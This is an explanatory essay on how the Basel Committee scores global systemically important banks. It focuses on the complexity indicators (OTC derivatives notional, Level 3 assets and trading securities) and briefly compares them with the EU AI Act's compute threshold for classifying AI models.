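# Complexity indicators in bank designation and their possible AI counterparts

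## How banks are designated and why complexity counts

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure would seriously harm the world financial system. Each year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes common banking rules, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would cause. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, then designates the banks above a cut-off by putting them on a published list. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial Stability Board releases 2025 G-SIB list* (2025), FSB member countries hold these banks to stricter rules on capital, supervision, how easily the authorities could wind them down, and total loss-absorbing capacity (equity plus long-term debt that can take losses when a bank fails).

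The FSB named the first group in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the year before, two of them in new positions. BNP Paribas's capital surcharge will rise to 2% and MUFG's will fall to 1%, according to Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) that, according to the FSB, complexity had the largest effect on the changes in scores. The FSB (2025) had given much the same explanation a year earlier, when Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down.

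Complexity makes up one fifth of a bank's score. The Committee measures it with the face amount of a bank's privately traded derivatives, the assets the bank must value without observable market inputs, and some of the securities it holds at fair value. Governments have begun to classify AI models too, so far largely by the amount of computation used to train them. They face the same problem that bank supervisors faced earlier, because the properties that would make a failure hard to contain do not appear in any account or log.

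### Why the score measures impact

A failing bank hurts people who had no part in running it. Its lenders lose money, some of them fail in turn, and credit dries up for ordinary firms. The Basel Committee's current rules, *Global systemically important banks*, start from the observation that a bank maximising its own profit has no reason to count those losses. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, they also lend to it more cheaply and watch it less closely, so the bank can take more risk at the public's expense. Economists call this moral hazard. The Committee wrote in the cover note to its original rules, *Global systemically important banks* (2011), that authorities had few options other than public support in the crisis before the reforms.

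The reforms use extra capital to make bank failures less likely and better resolution arrangements to make them less damaging. Resolution is the orderly winding down of a failed bank by the authorities. Typically, an official agency takes control, keeps payments and other vital services running, imposes losses on shareholders and some creditors, and sells or closes the rest of the bank. Resolvability is how feasible this would be for a particular bank.

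The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do and ignores how likely the bank is to fail. In terms the Committee borrows from credit analysis, it measures something like "loss given default" rather than "probability of default". Expected damage is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage a failure would do. If one bank's collapse would do four times the harm of another's, the two pose equal expected damage only when the first is a quarter as likely to collapse. The surcharge then lowers the probability of failure.

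The Basel Committee used this reasoning to judge how large the surcharge should be. Its analysis suggested extra capital of roughly 1% to 8% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness), with most estimates around 2% to 4%. The committee chose 1% to 2.5% for the banks then on the list, in the lower half of the range, because its measures of systemic risk were uncertain and it wanted the benefits to clearly exceed the costs.

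Some commenters on the draft wanted indicators that responded to the riskiness of a bank's exposures. The Committee refused, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with identical reported amounts receive identical scores. This can look unfair to the cautious bank, but ordinary capital requirements already rise with the riskiness of a bank's assets. A score that also tracked riskiness would count the same risk twice and be a poorer measure of what happens after a failure.

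### The formula, the cut-off and the buckets

The scoring starts from a sample made up of the 75 largest banks in the world by total exposures, any bank designated the year before, and banks that national supervisors add on their own judgement. Each bank supplies figures for its last financial year-end, and national authorities validate them, as the Basel Committee explains. The figures cover thirteen indicators, which are reported quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the score.

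| Category | Indicators and their weight in the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims abroad (10%), liabilities abroad (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system (6.67%), liabilities within it (6.67%), securities outstanding (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
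| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives notional (6.67%), Level 3 assets (6.67%), trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67%) |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000:

**indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000**

A bank that accounts for 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on size. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category (giving underwriting and trading volume half weight), then averages the five category scores and rounds to a whole number. In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 points after finding that it weighed more heavily than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. Without that cap, a bank that was the entire sample would score 10,000.

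Dividing by the sample total puts very different quantities on one scale. The Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists totals of €715.9 trillion for derivatives notional and €756 billion for Level 3 assets at the end of 2024. To score 100 points on the corresponding indicator, a bank would need about €7.2 trillion of derivatives notional or €7.6 billion of Level 3 assets.

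A hypothetical bank with €50 trillion of derivatives notional, €15 billion of Level 3 assets and €150 billion of trading and available-for-sale securities would score about 698, 198 and 337 on the three complexity indicators, measured against end-2024 totals. Its complexity score would be the average of these, 411. If it also scored 300 on size, 280 on cross-jurisdictional activity, 250 on interconnectedness and 200 on substitutability, its overall score would be the average of the five categories, 288. With a complexity score of zero, its overall score would be 206, so complexity adds 82 points, which is most of the distance between one surcharge level and the next.

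The cut-off for designation is 130 points. Above it, the Committee sorts banks into buckets 100 points wide. Each bucket carries a surcharge of common equity (mainly money from shareholders and retained profits), set as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The thresholds have not changed since the Committee set them using end-2012 data. The bank counts below are 第一财经's figures for the 2026 list.

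| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, among them Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and MUFG |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, among them Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The surcharge rises in half-point steps until the fifth bucket, where it rises by a full point. The Committee left that bucket empty at the start so that the largest banks would face a steep increase if they became more important. If a bank scores beyond the fourth bucket, the rules require the Committee to add new buckets with still higher surcharges.

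Supervisors can override the calculated score, though the Basel Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. To guard against favouritism, the Committee requires stronger justification from a home supervisor who wants a lower surcharge for its own bank than from one who wants a higher surcharge. Supervisors in other countries need stronger justification to propose a higher surcharge than a lower one. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

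Because the Committee publishes the sample totals and thresholds, anyone with a bank's disclosures can reproduce its score. This lets a bank plan its capital, but it also shows the bank exactly which amounts to cut to lower its score. The method is still changing, partly for that reason. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing, the practice of reducing a reported figure around the measurement date and letting it rise again afterwards. On the same day it opened a consultation on the scoring method.

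### What complexity stands for

The Committee has a complexity category because it expects a bank's failure to do more damage the more complex its business, structure and operations are. The more complex the bank, it says, "the greater are the costs and time needed to resolve the bank". Time matters because a bank loses value while the authorities are resolving it. Clients and key staff leave, and trading partners who do not know whether they will be paid try to protect themselves by pulling out.

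That explanation concerns only resolvability, but the choice of indicators also involves opacity, the degree to which outsiders cannot tell what a bank's positions are worth. Derivatives notional fits the official reason fairly well, since it roughly indicates how much contractual business the authorities would have to close out or transfer. Level 3 assets are mainly a measure of opacity, because their values depend on the bank's own estimates. Trading and available-for-sale securities don't quite fit either idea. They matter because of the losses that a rushed sale would cause to the failed bank and to everyone else holding the same securities.

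Opaque banks are often hard to resolve, because an agency that has to sell a failed bank's assets over a weekend will struggle if no buyer can tell what they are worth. But a bank can have one problem without the other. A bank that held only government bonds and listed shares, spread over several hundred subsidiaries in forty countries, would be easy to value, but winding it down would still take years of negotiation between courts and regulators. If a bank in one country had a single large book of private loans that no outsider could price, an agency could move the whole book into a holding company and let the loans run off. A score that adds opacity and difficulty of resolution together cannot show which problem a bank has, and the remedies differ. Better disclosure, for example, would do little for the bank with hundreds of subsidiaries.

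Neither resolvability nor opacity can be measured directly. A bank's resolvability is fully tested only when the bank fails, so supervisors have to judge plans for an event that has not occurred. Outsiders cannot tell how far an opaque bank's valuations are off, because they do not have the correct values. In 2011 the Basel Committee called its indicators "proxies designed to identify the main aspects of G-SIB status" and described the measurement of systemic importance as at an early stage.

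The proxies also leave out much of the Committee's own definition, which includes structural and operational complexity. All three indicators are sums of money, and none of them counts subsidiaries, legal systems or computer systems. The score fills part of this gap by counting a bank's global reach under cross-jurisdictional activity, and the Basel Committee notes that greater reach makes a bank harder to resolve. Supervisors may not adjust a score for the quality of the home country's system for winding down banks. National authorities can instead impose a higher surcharge on a bank that lacks an effective and credible resolution plan.

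### AI models, agents and compute thresholds

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training until the program performs well on examples. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading files and running code, choosing each step based on the last result. A deployment is a model or agent put to a particular use by a particular operator, with its own instructions, permissions and users. The same model might answer homework questions in one deployment and manage a power company's servers in another. Opacity here means the degree to which outsiders cannot tell why a model behaves as it does. Bank supervisors have a simpler task in one respect, because they score the whole consolidated banking group as a single unit. In *AI, Digital Platforms,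 and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) relay the criticism that the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk at the level of the model, while many harms arise in particular applications.

The Act classifies models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, though it also lists other criteria for designation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs to the class with extra obligations, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would cross that threshold in about 29 days. A developer can calculate the figure from its hardware and training time. Hacker and colleagues object that the threshold may miss smaller systems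 embedded deeply in critical infrastructure and catch large models on which few institutions depend. They add that advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in computing efficiency had already put the threshold in doubt before authorities properly applied it. Training compute is closest to total exposures, the bank score's only indicator of size, and the presumption has no counterpart to the score's complexity category.

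## The notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on the price of something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or oil. Banks trade some derivatives in standard form on exchanges. They negotiate the rest privately with clients or other banks, and the complexity score counts these over-the-counter (OTC) contracts. The most common is the interest-rate swap. For example, a manufacturer that has borrowed €100 million at a floating rate might want to fix its interest costs. It agrees to pay a bank 3% a year on €100 million for five years, and the bank agrees to pay the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate is 3.5% in the first year, the bank owes €3.5 million and the manufacturer owes €3 million, so the bank pays the €500,000 difference.

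The €100 million is the notional amount. Neither side lends it or hands it over, and it is used only to calculate the payments, which are percentages of it. The swap's value is much smaller. If the going rate for such a swap rose to 4% just after the two sides signed, the manufacturer would save €1 million a year by paying 3% instead. Over five years, those savings would be worth about €4.5 million today. The manufacturer would lose roughly that amount if the bank failed and it had to buy a replacement swap, though any collateral it held from the bank would reduce the loss.

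A derivative's notional amount does not reflect its maturity, which strongly affects its risk. When interest rates move by a hundredth of a percentage point, a three-month swap on €100 million gains or loses about €2,500, while a thirty-year swap on the same sum gains or loses nearly €200,000. Both swaps add €100 million to the notional amount a bank reports.

### What a bank has to report

Under the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), each bank reports the notional amount of all its outstanding OTC derivatives, whatever kind of risk they cover. It reports contracts that settle directly between the two parties (bilateral contracts) separately from those that settle through a central counterparty, or clearing house. A clearing house steps between the two sides of a trade, so that each has a contract with it instead of with the other, and collects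 collateral from both. The score uses the sum of the two amounts.

Banks include the contracts of their insurance subsidiaries and leave out contracts between companies in the same group. They cannot deduct collateral. They also report every trade in full, even if it is covered by a master netting agreement, under which two parties combine all their trades into a single sum if one of them defaults.

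If the manufacturer's bank protects itself by making the opposite swap with another dealer, it reports €200 million, even though gains on one contract cancel losses on the other. If it moves the second swap to a clearing house, €100 million moves from one part of the form to the other, but the total stays at €200 million.

The Committee could have allowed netting, as it does in the cross-jurisdictional activity section of the same instructions. There, a bank reporting the market value of foreign derivatives may offset positive values against negative ones when it has an enforceable netting agreement with the counterparty. The Committee chose the gross amount for the complexity indicator because that indicator has a different purpose.

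### The lesson of Lehman Brothers

When the Basel Committee proposed the indicator in July 2011, it described notional amounts as a measure of market size. But it argued for counting them because a bank with more OTC derivatives outside clearing houses has more complex activities, which matters most when authorities have to wind the bank down. The only evidence it cited was the failure of Lehman Brothers.

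When Lehman, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, several of its legal entities together had more than 900,000 derivative contracts, with a notional amount of about $35 trillion. Under the standard master agreement, the bankruptcy allowed each counterparty to terminate its contracts with Lehman, value them and claim or pay one net sum. Counterparties could do this immediately because US law exempts derivatives from the freeze that stops most other creditors from acting on their own. They had terminated most of the contracts by the start of 2009.

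Agreeing on what each side owed took much longer. Each counterparty valued its own trades, at a time when many markets had no reliable prices. Assured Guaranty, a financial insurer, terminated credit derivatives with Lehman's London arm and calculated that Lehman owed it about $25 million. Lehman's administrators at first said that Assured owed Lehman about $1.4 billion. A New York court decided the case in Assured's favour in 2023, more than fourteen years after the bankruptcy.

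Lehman's cleared swaps caused much less trouble. LCH.Clearnet, a clearing house in London, took over a portfolio of some 66,000 interest-rate swaps with a notional amount of $9 trillion. It hedged the portfolio, auctioned it to other member banks and finished in about three weeks. Lehman's collateral covered the cost, with money left over.

No good figure exists for the cost of the rest of the close-out. Alvarez & Marsal, the restructuring firm that ran the bankrupt estate, estimated in late 2008 that a planned bankruptcy might have preserved as much as $75 billion. That estimate covers the whole estate, and nobody can say with confidence how much of it was due to derivatives.

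On these numbers, the cleared swaps made up about a quarter of Lehman's notional amount but only around 7% of its contracts, and authorities and creditors could stop worrying about them within a month. This fits the Committee's 2011 reasoning well but the indicator less well. The reasoning was about the number of contracts, while the indicator adds up their face amounts, so one swap on €1 billion counts as much as a thousand swaps on €1 million. The Committee also said in 2011 that its focus was on contracts outside clearing houses, whereas the present form counts cleared contracts in full.

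There is a case for including cleared derivatives, because a clearing house that has to auction a very large member's book needs other banks willing to buy it, and they are hardest to find in a general crisis. Still, Lehman's case would lead few people to give a euro of cleared notional the same weight as a euro of bilateral notional.

### Compression

Dealers accumulate swaps that largely cancel out. Suppose a bank has two swaps with the same clearing house, with the same maturity and the same fixed rate. On one it pays the fixed rate on €100 million, and on the other it receives the fixed rate on €90 million. Its reported notional is €190 million. Write *f* for the floating rate and *c* for the fixed rate, and the bank's yearly income in millions of euros is

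**100 × (*f* − *c*) − 90 × (*f* − *c*) = 10 × (*f* − *c*)**

A single swap on €10 million would produce the same net payments. If the bank and the clearing house replace the two old swaps with it, reported notional falls by 95% and the bank's exposure to interest rates stays the same. This is called compression, and it works even when the fixed rates differ. If the bank pays 3% on the €100 million and receives 2.8% on the €90 million, it pays a net €480,000 a year in fixed interest, the same as on a €10 million swap at a fixed rate of 4.8%.

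Groups of banks can do the same thing together. If bank A pays fixed to B on €100 million, B pays fixed to C and C pays fixed to A, all on the same terms, each of them reports €200 million and none has a net position. They can cancel all three contracts.

Compression happens on a large scale. Clarus, a derivatives data firm, wrote in *G-SIB Mechanics and Definitions* (2019) that LCH's SwapClear, a clearing service, was compressing over $2 trillion of notional a day. It also estimated that HSBC had compressed at least €4.3 trillion in a year, which kept its score just under the 430-point threshold and its extra capital requirement half a percentage point lower. Clarus had no data on how much any single bank compressed, so it inferred the HSBC figure from the bank's score. The arithmetic is plausible, though, because €4.3 trillion equals 81 points on the notional indicator against the sample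 total for the end of 2018, or a little over 5 points on the overall score.

The notional amount builds up again between rounds of compression. *ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US G SIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), from three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, describes the pattern. Dealers compress the most liquid products about once a week and others less often, and trading bunches around those dates. Banks also add swaps solely to remove leftover risk, which raises reported notional too. The associations therefore asked the Federal Reserve to average notional over month-ends, because they said the daily values it had proposed would overstate the size of a bank's book.

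They represent the banks that pay the surcharge, but their account of how notional grows is sound. Although a daily average does overstate market risk, swaps awaiting compression are real contracts, and if the bank failed before compressing them, somebody would have to deal with them. Compression is useful for the same reason. It leaves the bank's market risk unchanged but reduces the number of contracts to unwind, which is what the Committee said it cared about.

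### Standing between client and clearing house

Only member banks deal directly with a clearing house. A pension fund that wants to clear a €100 million swap has to go through a member bank, and the notional amount the bank reports depends on the legal form of the service.

In the first form, the bank acts as a principal. It has one contract with the fund and a matching one with the clearing house, and the Basel Committee requires it to report both, which makes €200 million. In the second form, common in the United States, the bank acts as an agent. The fund itself is the party to the cleared contract, and the bank guarantees to the clearing house that the fund will pay. Because the bank is not a direct counterparty, it reports nothing. (If it also guarantees to the fund that the clearing house will perform, the notional counts after all.)

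The bank's risk is much the same either way, because it must pay the clearing house if rates move against the fund and the fund cannot pay. But the amount counted in the bank's complexity score is €200 million in one case and zero in the other.

In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed to count agency clearing in the complexity and interconnectedness categories. The industry objected that this would penalize banks for providing a service that regulators had spent years promoting. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, argued in a column carried by Mondo Visione that the G-SIB proposal and new Basel III capital rules would together raise the capital required for US G-SIBs' client clearing by more than 80%. The figure combines two sets of rules, so it does not show how much the notional indicator alone would have added. The Federal Reserve rescinded the 2023 proposal in its *Regulatory Capital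 Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), and ISDA, SIFMA and IIF welcomed the new proposal's omission of agency clearing.

There was a case for the 2023 version. When a clearing bank fails, the authorities must find another bank to take over its clients' positions under both the agency model and the principal model, so a consistent indicator would count some of this work in both. Counting a principal's matched pair twice is harder to defend, since the two contracts exist only because of each other.

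### Swaps split in the move away from LIBOR

LIBOR was a set of benchmark interest rates based on what banks said it cost them to borrow from one another. Authorities phased it out after traders at several banks manipulated it, and clearing houses then had to convert a large stock of swaps to new benchmarks.

Some clearing houses terminated each basis swap and replaced it with two ordinary swaps, which doubled the notional amount but left the bank's position unchanged. In a basis swap, two parties exchange one floating rate for another, for example a three-month rate for a six-month rate. In the first replacement swap, the bank receives the three-month rate and pays a fixed rate. In the second, it receives the same fixed rate and pays the six-month rate. The fixed payments cancel, so the bank still receives the three-month rate and pays the six-month rate. A basis swap on €100 million becomes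 two swaps with a total notional of €200 million, and the total stays doubled until the original trade would have matured.

The Basel Committee tells banks to report the two replacements and leave out the terminated original. It applies the same rule to "overlay" swaps, which clearing houses added to preserve a last LIBOR payment due between the conversion and the end of the benchmark. The overlays doubled or tripled the notional amount of the affected trades, depending on the clearing house. In these cases the indicator rose because of a bookkeeping decision that the bank did not make. Because the new swaps were all centrally cleared, they would have added almost no work in a resolution.

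### The sample total

The Basel Committee divides each bank's notional amount by a sample total. This total fell from €640 trillion at the end of 2013 to €503 trillion at the end of 2017, then rose to €716 trillion at the end of 2024. It is larger than the market it describes because when two banks in the sample enter a swap with each other, both report it.

Much of the 21% fall in notional amounts, and of the 42% rise that followed, had causes other than changes in risk. Total exposures across the sample grew from €66 trillion in 2013 to €112 trillion in 2024. For each euro of total exposures, banks had about €9.70 of derivatives notional in 2013, €6.90 in 2017 and €6.40 in 2024. By this measure, the derivatives business shrank relative to the banks that run it, mostly in the first four years.

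Exchange rates affect the totals too, because banks write many of their swaps in dollars and the Committee adds them up in euros. Converted into dollars at each year-end's rate, the total fell 32% up to 2017 and has risen 23% since, slightly more than half the increase in euros. Currency moves can also change the banks' ranking even if their contracts stay the same. According to Risk.net's *G-Sibs* page, a weaker dollar moved Deutsche Bank past JP Morgan in the latest assessment, making it the second-largest OTC derivatives dealer after Barclays.

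### Netted measures and the reply to them

The obvious remedy is to count only what remains after offsetting positions cancel. In 2018 economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, introduced such a measure for interest-rate swaps, called entity-netted notional. They first convert each swap into the amount of a five-year swap with the same sensitivity to interest rates. At rates around 3%, a ten-year swap on €100 million becomes about €186 million, and a three-month swap of the same size becomes a few million. They then net long positions against short ones for each pair of counterparties in each currency, and add up what is left. At the end of 2017, swaps with a gross notional of $179 trillion came to about $15 trillion on this measure.

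Netting by counterparty would deal with two of the three distortions. The following figures show this for swaps on €100 million or, for compression, €100 million and €90 million. For simplicity, they leave out the conversion to five-year swaps.

| Event | Gross notional, € million | Netted by counterparty, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of two offsetting swaps | 190 falls to 10 | 10 before and after |
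| Bank clears a client's swap as principal | 0 rises to 200 | 0 rises to 200 |
| Clearing house splits a basis swap in two | 100 rises to 200 | About 0 before and after |

Netting does not cancel out client-cleared trades because the client and the clearing house are different counterparties, so what one owes the bank cannot offset what the bank owes the other. An indicator would need a special rule for matched pairs to correct this.

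In 2019 Clarus called it "crude" that the score uses a notional-based measure instead of a risk-based one. The criticism is right if the score is treated as a measure of risk. But the complexity category is meant to estimate how hard a bank would be to wind down, and netted figures have a serious weakness for that purpose. Before two parties can work out the net sum owed, someone must value every contract between them. Netting reduces the final payment but not this valuation work, on which Lehman's creditors spent years.

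A netted figure also assumes that offsetting positions will keep offsetting each other during a failure, but they may not. Counterparties have the right to terminate their contracts, and those who would gain from terminating will do so sooner than those who would have to pay. A dealer with a balanced book can therefore lose half of its hedges over a weekend.

Another advantage of gross notional, which its critics tend to overlook, is that it is hard to dispute, because the amount is written in the contract. Once trading stops, a derivative's market value and its sensitivity to interest rates both depend on a model. In 2011 the Basel Committee kept notional in the score and listed the gross market value of OTC derivatives among the supplementary figures that supervisors could consult when adjusting a score.

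If the aim is to measure the work of unwinding contracts, counting them would be more direct than adding up their notional amounts in euros. A count would also treat a three-month swap and a thirty-year swap alike, but that would be reasonable for a measure of work. Lehman's cleared swaps averaged about $136 million each and its other contracts about $31 million, so notional gave more weight per contract to the cleared swaps, which were easier to close.

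Giving more weight to bilateral notional would modestly improve the indicator and require no new data, because banks already report cleared and bilateral notional separately. It would bring the indicator closer to the Committee's 2011 argument and directly reward banks for moving contracts into a clearing house. The present sum rewards this only indirectly, because clearing makes compression easier.

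## Level 3 assets and trading securities

A contract fixes a derivative's notional amount, so a bank has little discretion over the figure it reports. The other two complexity indicators depend on how the bank classifies its own assets. Level 3 assets are those the bank carries at fair value using significant inputs that are unobservable in a market. Trading and available-for-sale securities are bonds and shares held at fair value, excluding the most liquid ones.

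Fair value is the price the bank would get for an asset in an orderly sale on the reporting date. The main alternative is amortised cost, which starts at what the bank paid and moves gradually towards the sum the borrower will repay, regardless of changes in market prices. Banks carry most ordinary loans at amortised cost, so neither indicator includes much of a typical balance sheet.

### How an asset ends up in Level 3

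Accounting standards sort fair values into three levels according to the evidence behind them. A Level 1 value is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, such as the closing price of a large listed company's shares. A Level 2 value uses other market evidence. For example, a bank might value a company's six-year bond, which rarely trades, from the prices of the same company's five-year and seven-year bonds. A Level 3 value has at least one important input that lacks market evidence, so the bank estimates it. The Basel Committee calls these estimates the bank's "own assumptions about the assumptions that a market participant would use".

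Most valuations mix inputs of different quality. An asset takes the level of the lowest-level input that is significant to its whole valuation.

Suppose a bank holds a five-year bond from a private company, with a face value of €100 million and interest of 5% a year. The bank values it by discounting each payment at a yearly rate *r*:

**value = 5/(1+*r*) + 5/(1+*r*)² + 5/(1+*r*)³ + 5/(1+*r*)⁴ + 105/(1+*r*)⁵**

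The rate *r* has two parts. One is the five-year market interest rate, say 3%, which anyone can look up. The other is the credit spread, the extra yield that buyers want because the company might default. This company has no traded debt, so the bank estimates the spread from listed companies of similar size and indebtedness and adds something because the bond would be hard to sell. It uses a spread of 4% but accepts that a buyer might use anything from 2% to 6%.

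| Credit spread | Discount rate *r* | Value, € million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 100.0 |
| 4% (the bank's estimate) | 7% | 91.8 |
| 6% | 9% | 84.4 |

The unobservable spread can move the value by 8% or 9% either way. The bank decides whether that is significant, because the accounting guidance that the Committee reproduces contains no numerical threshold, only the statement that the assessment "requires judgement". HSBC has used a threshold of 5% of an instrument's value. A bank with that threshold would put this bond in Level 3, while a bank with a 10% threshold could put it in Level 2. Once the bond has two months left to maturity, the same uncertainty about the spread changes its value by only about €0.3 million, and both banks would put it in Level 2.

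If the bond is in Level 3, the bank reports the full €91.8 million, even though most of that value comes from the promised payments and an observable interest rate. It would report the same amount for an asset that could be worth anywhere between €40 million and €140 million. The indicator therefore measures how much of a bank's assets depend on estimates, but not how uncertain those estimates are.

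### Why the score includes them

In 2011 the Basel Committee said that a bank with a high proportion of Level 3 assets would face "severe problems in market valuation in case of distress", which would affect market confidence. When a bank is in trouble, its creditors want to know whether its assets still exceed its debts. They cannot check values that the bank estimated itself, so the cautious ones withdraw their money. Potential buyers of a failed bank's assets cannot check these values either, so they bid low or ask for a guarantee.

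The Committee's explanation for the indicator was about the proportion of a bank's assets in Level 3, but the indicator measures the amount. A bank with €10 billion of its €200 billion of assets in Level 3 (5%) scores half as many points as one with €20 billion of its €3 trillion in Level 3 (0.7%). Amounts suit a score that estimates damage to the financial system. But creditors are more likely to run from the smaller bank, since a modest error in valuing its Level 3 assets could wipe out much of its equity.

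The indicator also leaves out many assets that are just as hard to value, because the Basel Committee tells banks to exclude any asset whose fair value appears only in the notes to the accounts. A portfolio of private company loans worth €10 billion adds €10 billion if the bank carries it at fair value using its own estimates, but nothing if the bank carries it at amortised cost. Outsiders know equally little about the loans in both cases. A Level 3 bond that a bank holds for trading, however, counts twice, once in this indicator and once among trading securities.

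The Basel Committee's total for Level 3 assets across the sample fell from €658 billion at the end of 2014 to €387 billion at the end of 2017, then almost doubled to €756 billion at the end of 2024. Rule changes explain some of the rise. From 2018 a new international accounting standard, IFRS 9, required banks to carry at fair value some loans that they had previously carried at cost. From the end of 2021 the Committee included the assets of banks' insurance subsidiaries in full, and the total rose by €100 billion that year.

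### Whether investors discount Level 3 values

If outsiders distrust Level 3 values, a bank's share price should reflect it. Song, Thomas and Yi tested this in *Value Relevance of FAS No. 157 Fair Value Hierarchy Information* (2010), using 2008 quarterly reports from more than 400 US banks. They estimated how much a bank's share price rose with each extra dollar per share of assets in each level. Investors valued a dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets at close to a dollar and a dollar of Level 3 assets at roughly 70 cents. The discount was smaller at banks with stronger corporate governance, which suggests that investors partly doubted the people making the estimates.

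The year matters, though, because many Level 3 assets in 2008 were mortgage securities whose prices were still falling, so investors may have accepted the reported values and expected further declines. Goh, Li, Ng and Ow Yong extended the period to 2011 in *Market Pricing of Banks' Fair Value Assets Reported under SFAS 157 since the 2008 Financial Crisis* and found that the gap between Level 3 and the other levels narrowed as markets calmed.

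*Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan, 2016) estimates how investors value Level 3 assets using closed-end funds instead of banks. A bank's share price also reflects its loans, deposits and customer relationships, which its accounts do not carry at fair value, and these can distort the estimate for any one kind of asset. Closed-end funds are investment companies whose shares trade on an exchange and whose assets are nearly all carried at fair value. Investors in these funds valued Level 3 assets about as highly as Level 1 and Level 2 assets.

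The fund study is cleaner, and it makes a permanent discount on all Level 3 assets implausible. But closed-end funds borrow little and have no depositors who can run. The complexity category concerns a large, heavily indebted bank in trouble, so the results from 2008 are more relevant to it. They suggest that outsiders trust Level 3 values least when the authorities would most need them to.

### How managers use the discretion

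Comparing the values that different owners put on the same asset can reveal biased estimates. In *Missing the Marks?* (2011), Cici, Gibson and Merrick compared the month-end values that different US mutual funds put on identical corporate bonds. The values differed more for bonds that were harder to trade. The differences were also consistent with smoothing, in which a fund values its bonds generously after a bad month and cautiously after a good one so that its returns look steadier than they are.

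Banks can use their discretion over Level 3 valuations to enlarge losses as well as to hide them. *Big Bath Accounting Using Fair Value Measurement Discretion during the Financial Crisis* (Fiechter and Meyer, 2010) found that US bank holding companies already doing badly in 2008 reported unusually large Level 3 losses. A manager whose year is already bad has a reason to take every possible loss at once, because later results will then look better.

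A bank's own estimate can also be better than market evidence. Altamuro and Zhang showed this in 2013 for mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to a fee for collecting payments on other lenders' mortgages. Some banks valued these rights with market inputs (Level 2) and others with their own inputs (Level 3). The Level 3 values better reflected the cash the rights later produced. This is plausible because a bank knows how quickly its own customers repay, while market prices come from sales of other portfolios.

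Deutsche Bank provides the clearest case of an estimate that went wrong. It had bought credit protection from investors who put up only a small part of the money they might owe and could walk away if losses exceeded that amount. The risk that they would walk away had no market price. As markets worsened in 2008, Deutsche Bank changed its method of measuring this risk several times, then valued it at zero. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the bank's own estimates of the risk had ranged from $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. In 2015 Deutsche Bank paid $55 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

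The amount of Level 3 assets a bank holds shows how much an acquirer or a resolution authority would have to revalue from scratch, which makes it a reasonable, if coarse, indicator of opacity. A large amount does not show that the bank's valuations are wrong, or in which direction they might be wrong.

### Fire sales and the liquid-asset deduction

Trading and available-for-sale securities are counted for a different reason. A bank under severe stress may have to sell securities quickly, which pushes their prices down. Other banks that hold the same securities at fair value must then write them down, as the Basel Committee described in 2011.

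Suppose a failing bank sells €20 billion of corporate bonds in a week and the price falls by 5%. The bank loses €1 billion if it sells them all at the lower price. Other banks holding €200 billion of the same bonds at fair value would lose €10 billion in total, and any that are short of capital may have to sell too.

The 2011 proposal simply added up all securities in the two categories. The present formula removes those that a bank could sell easily even in a crisis:

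**indicator = trading securities + available-for-sale securities − Level 1 liquid assets − Level 2 liquid assets after haircuts**

Here "Level 1" and "Level 2" come from the Basel liquidity rules and are unrelated to the levels of fair value. Level 1 liquid assets are mainly the highest-quality government bonds. Level 2 liquid assets are somewhat less dependable, and the formula reduces their value by a percentage, called a haircut, before subtracting them.

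Consider a bank with €150 billion of trading securities and €250 billion of available-for-sale securities. Of this €400 billion, €200 billion are Level 1 liquid assets and €60 billion are Level 2 liquid assets with a 15% haircut, which leaves €51 billion to subtract:

**150 + 250 − 200 − 51 = 149**

The €149 billion consists of €140 billion of securities outside the liquid categories and the €9 billion haircut. The haircuts imply a different weight for each type of security.

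| Type of security | Haircut | Amount counted per €100 held |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds of the highest standing | None | €0 |
| Highly rated company bonds, bonds of US mortgage agencies | 15% | €15 |
| Highly rated residential mortgage securities | 25% | €25 |
| Medium-rated company bonds, shares in major indices | 50% | €50 |
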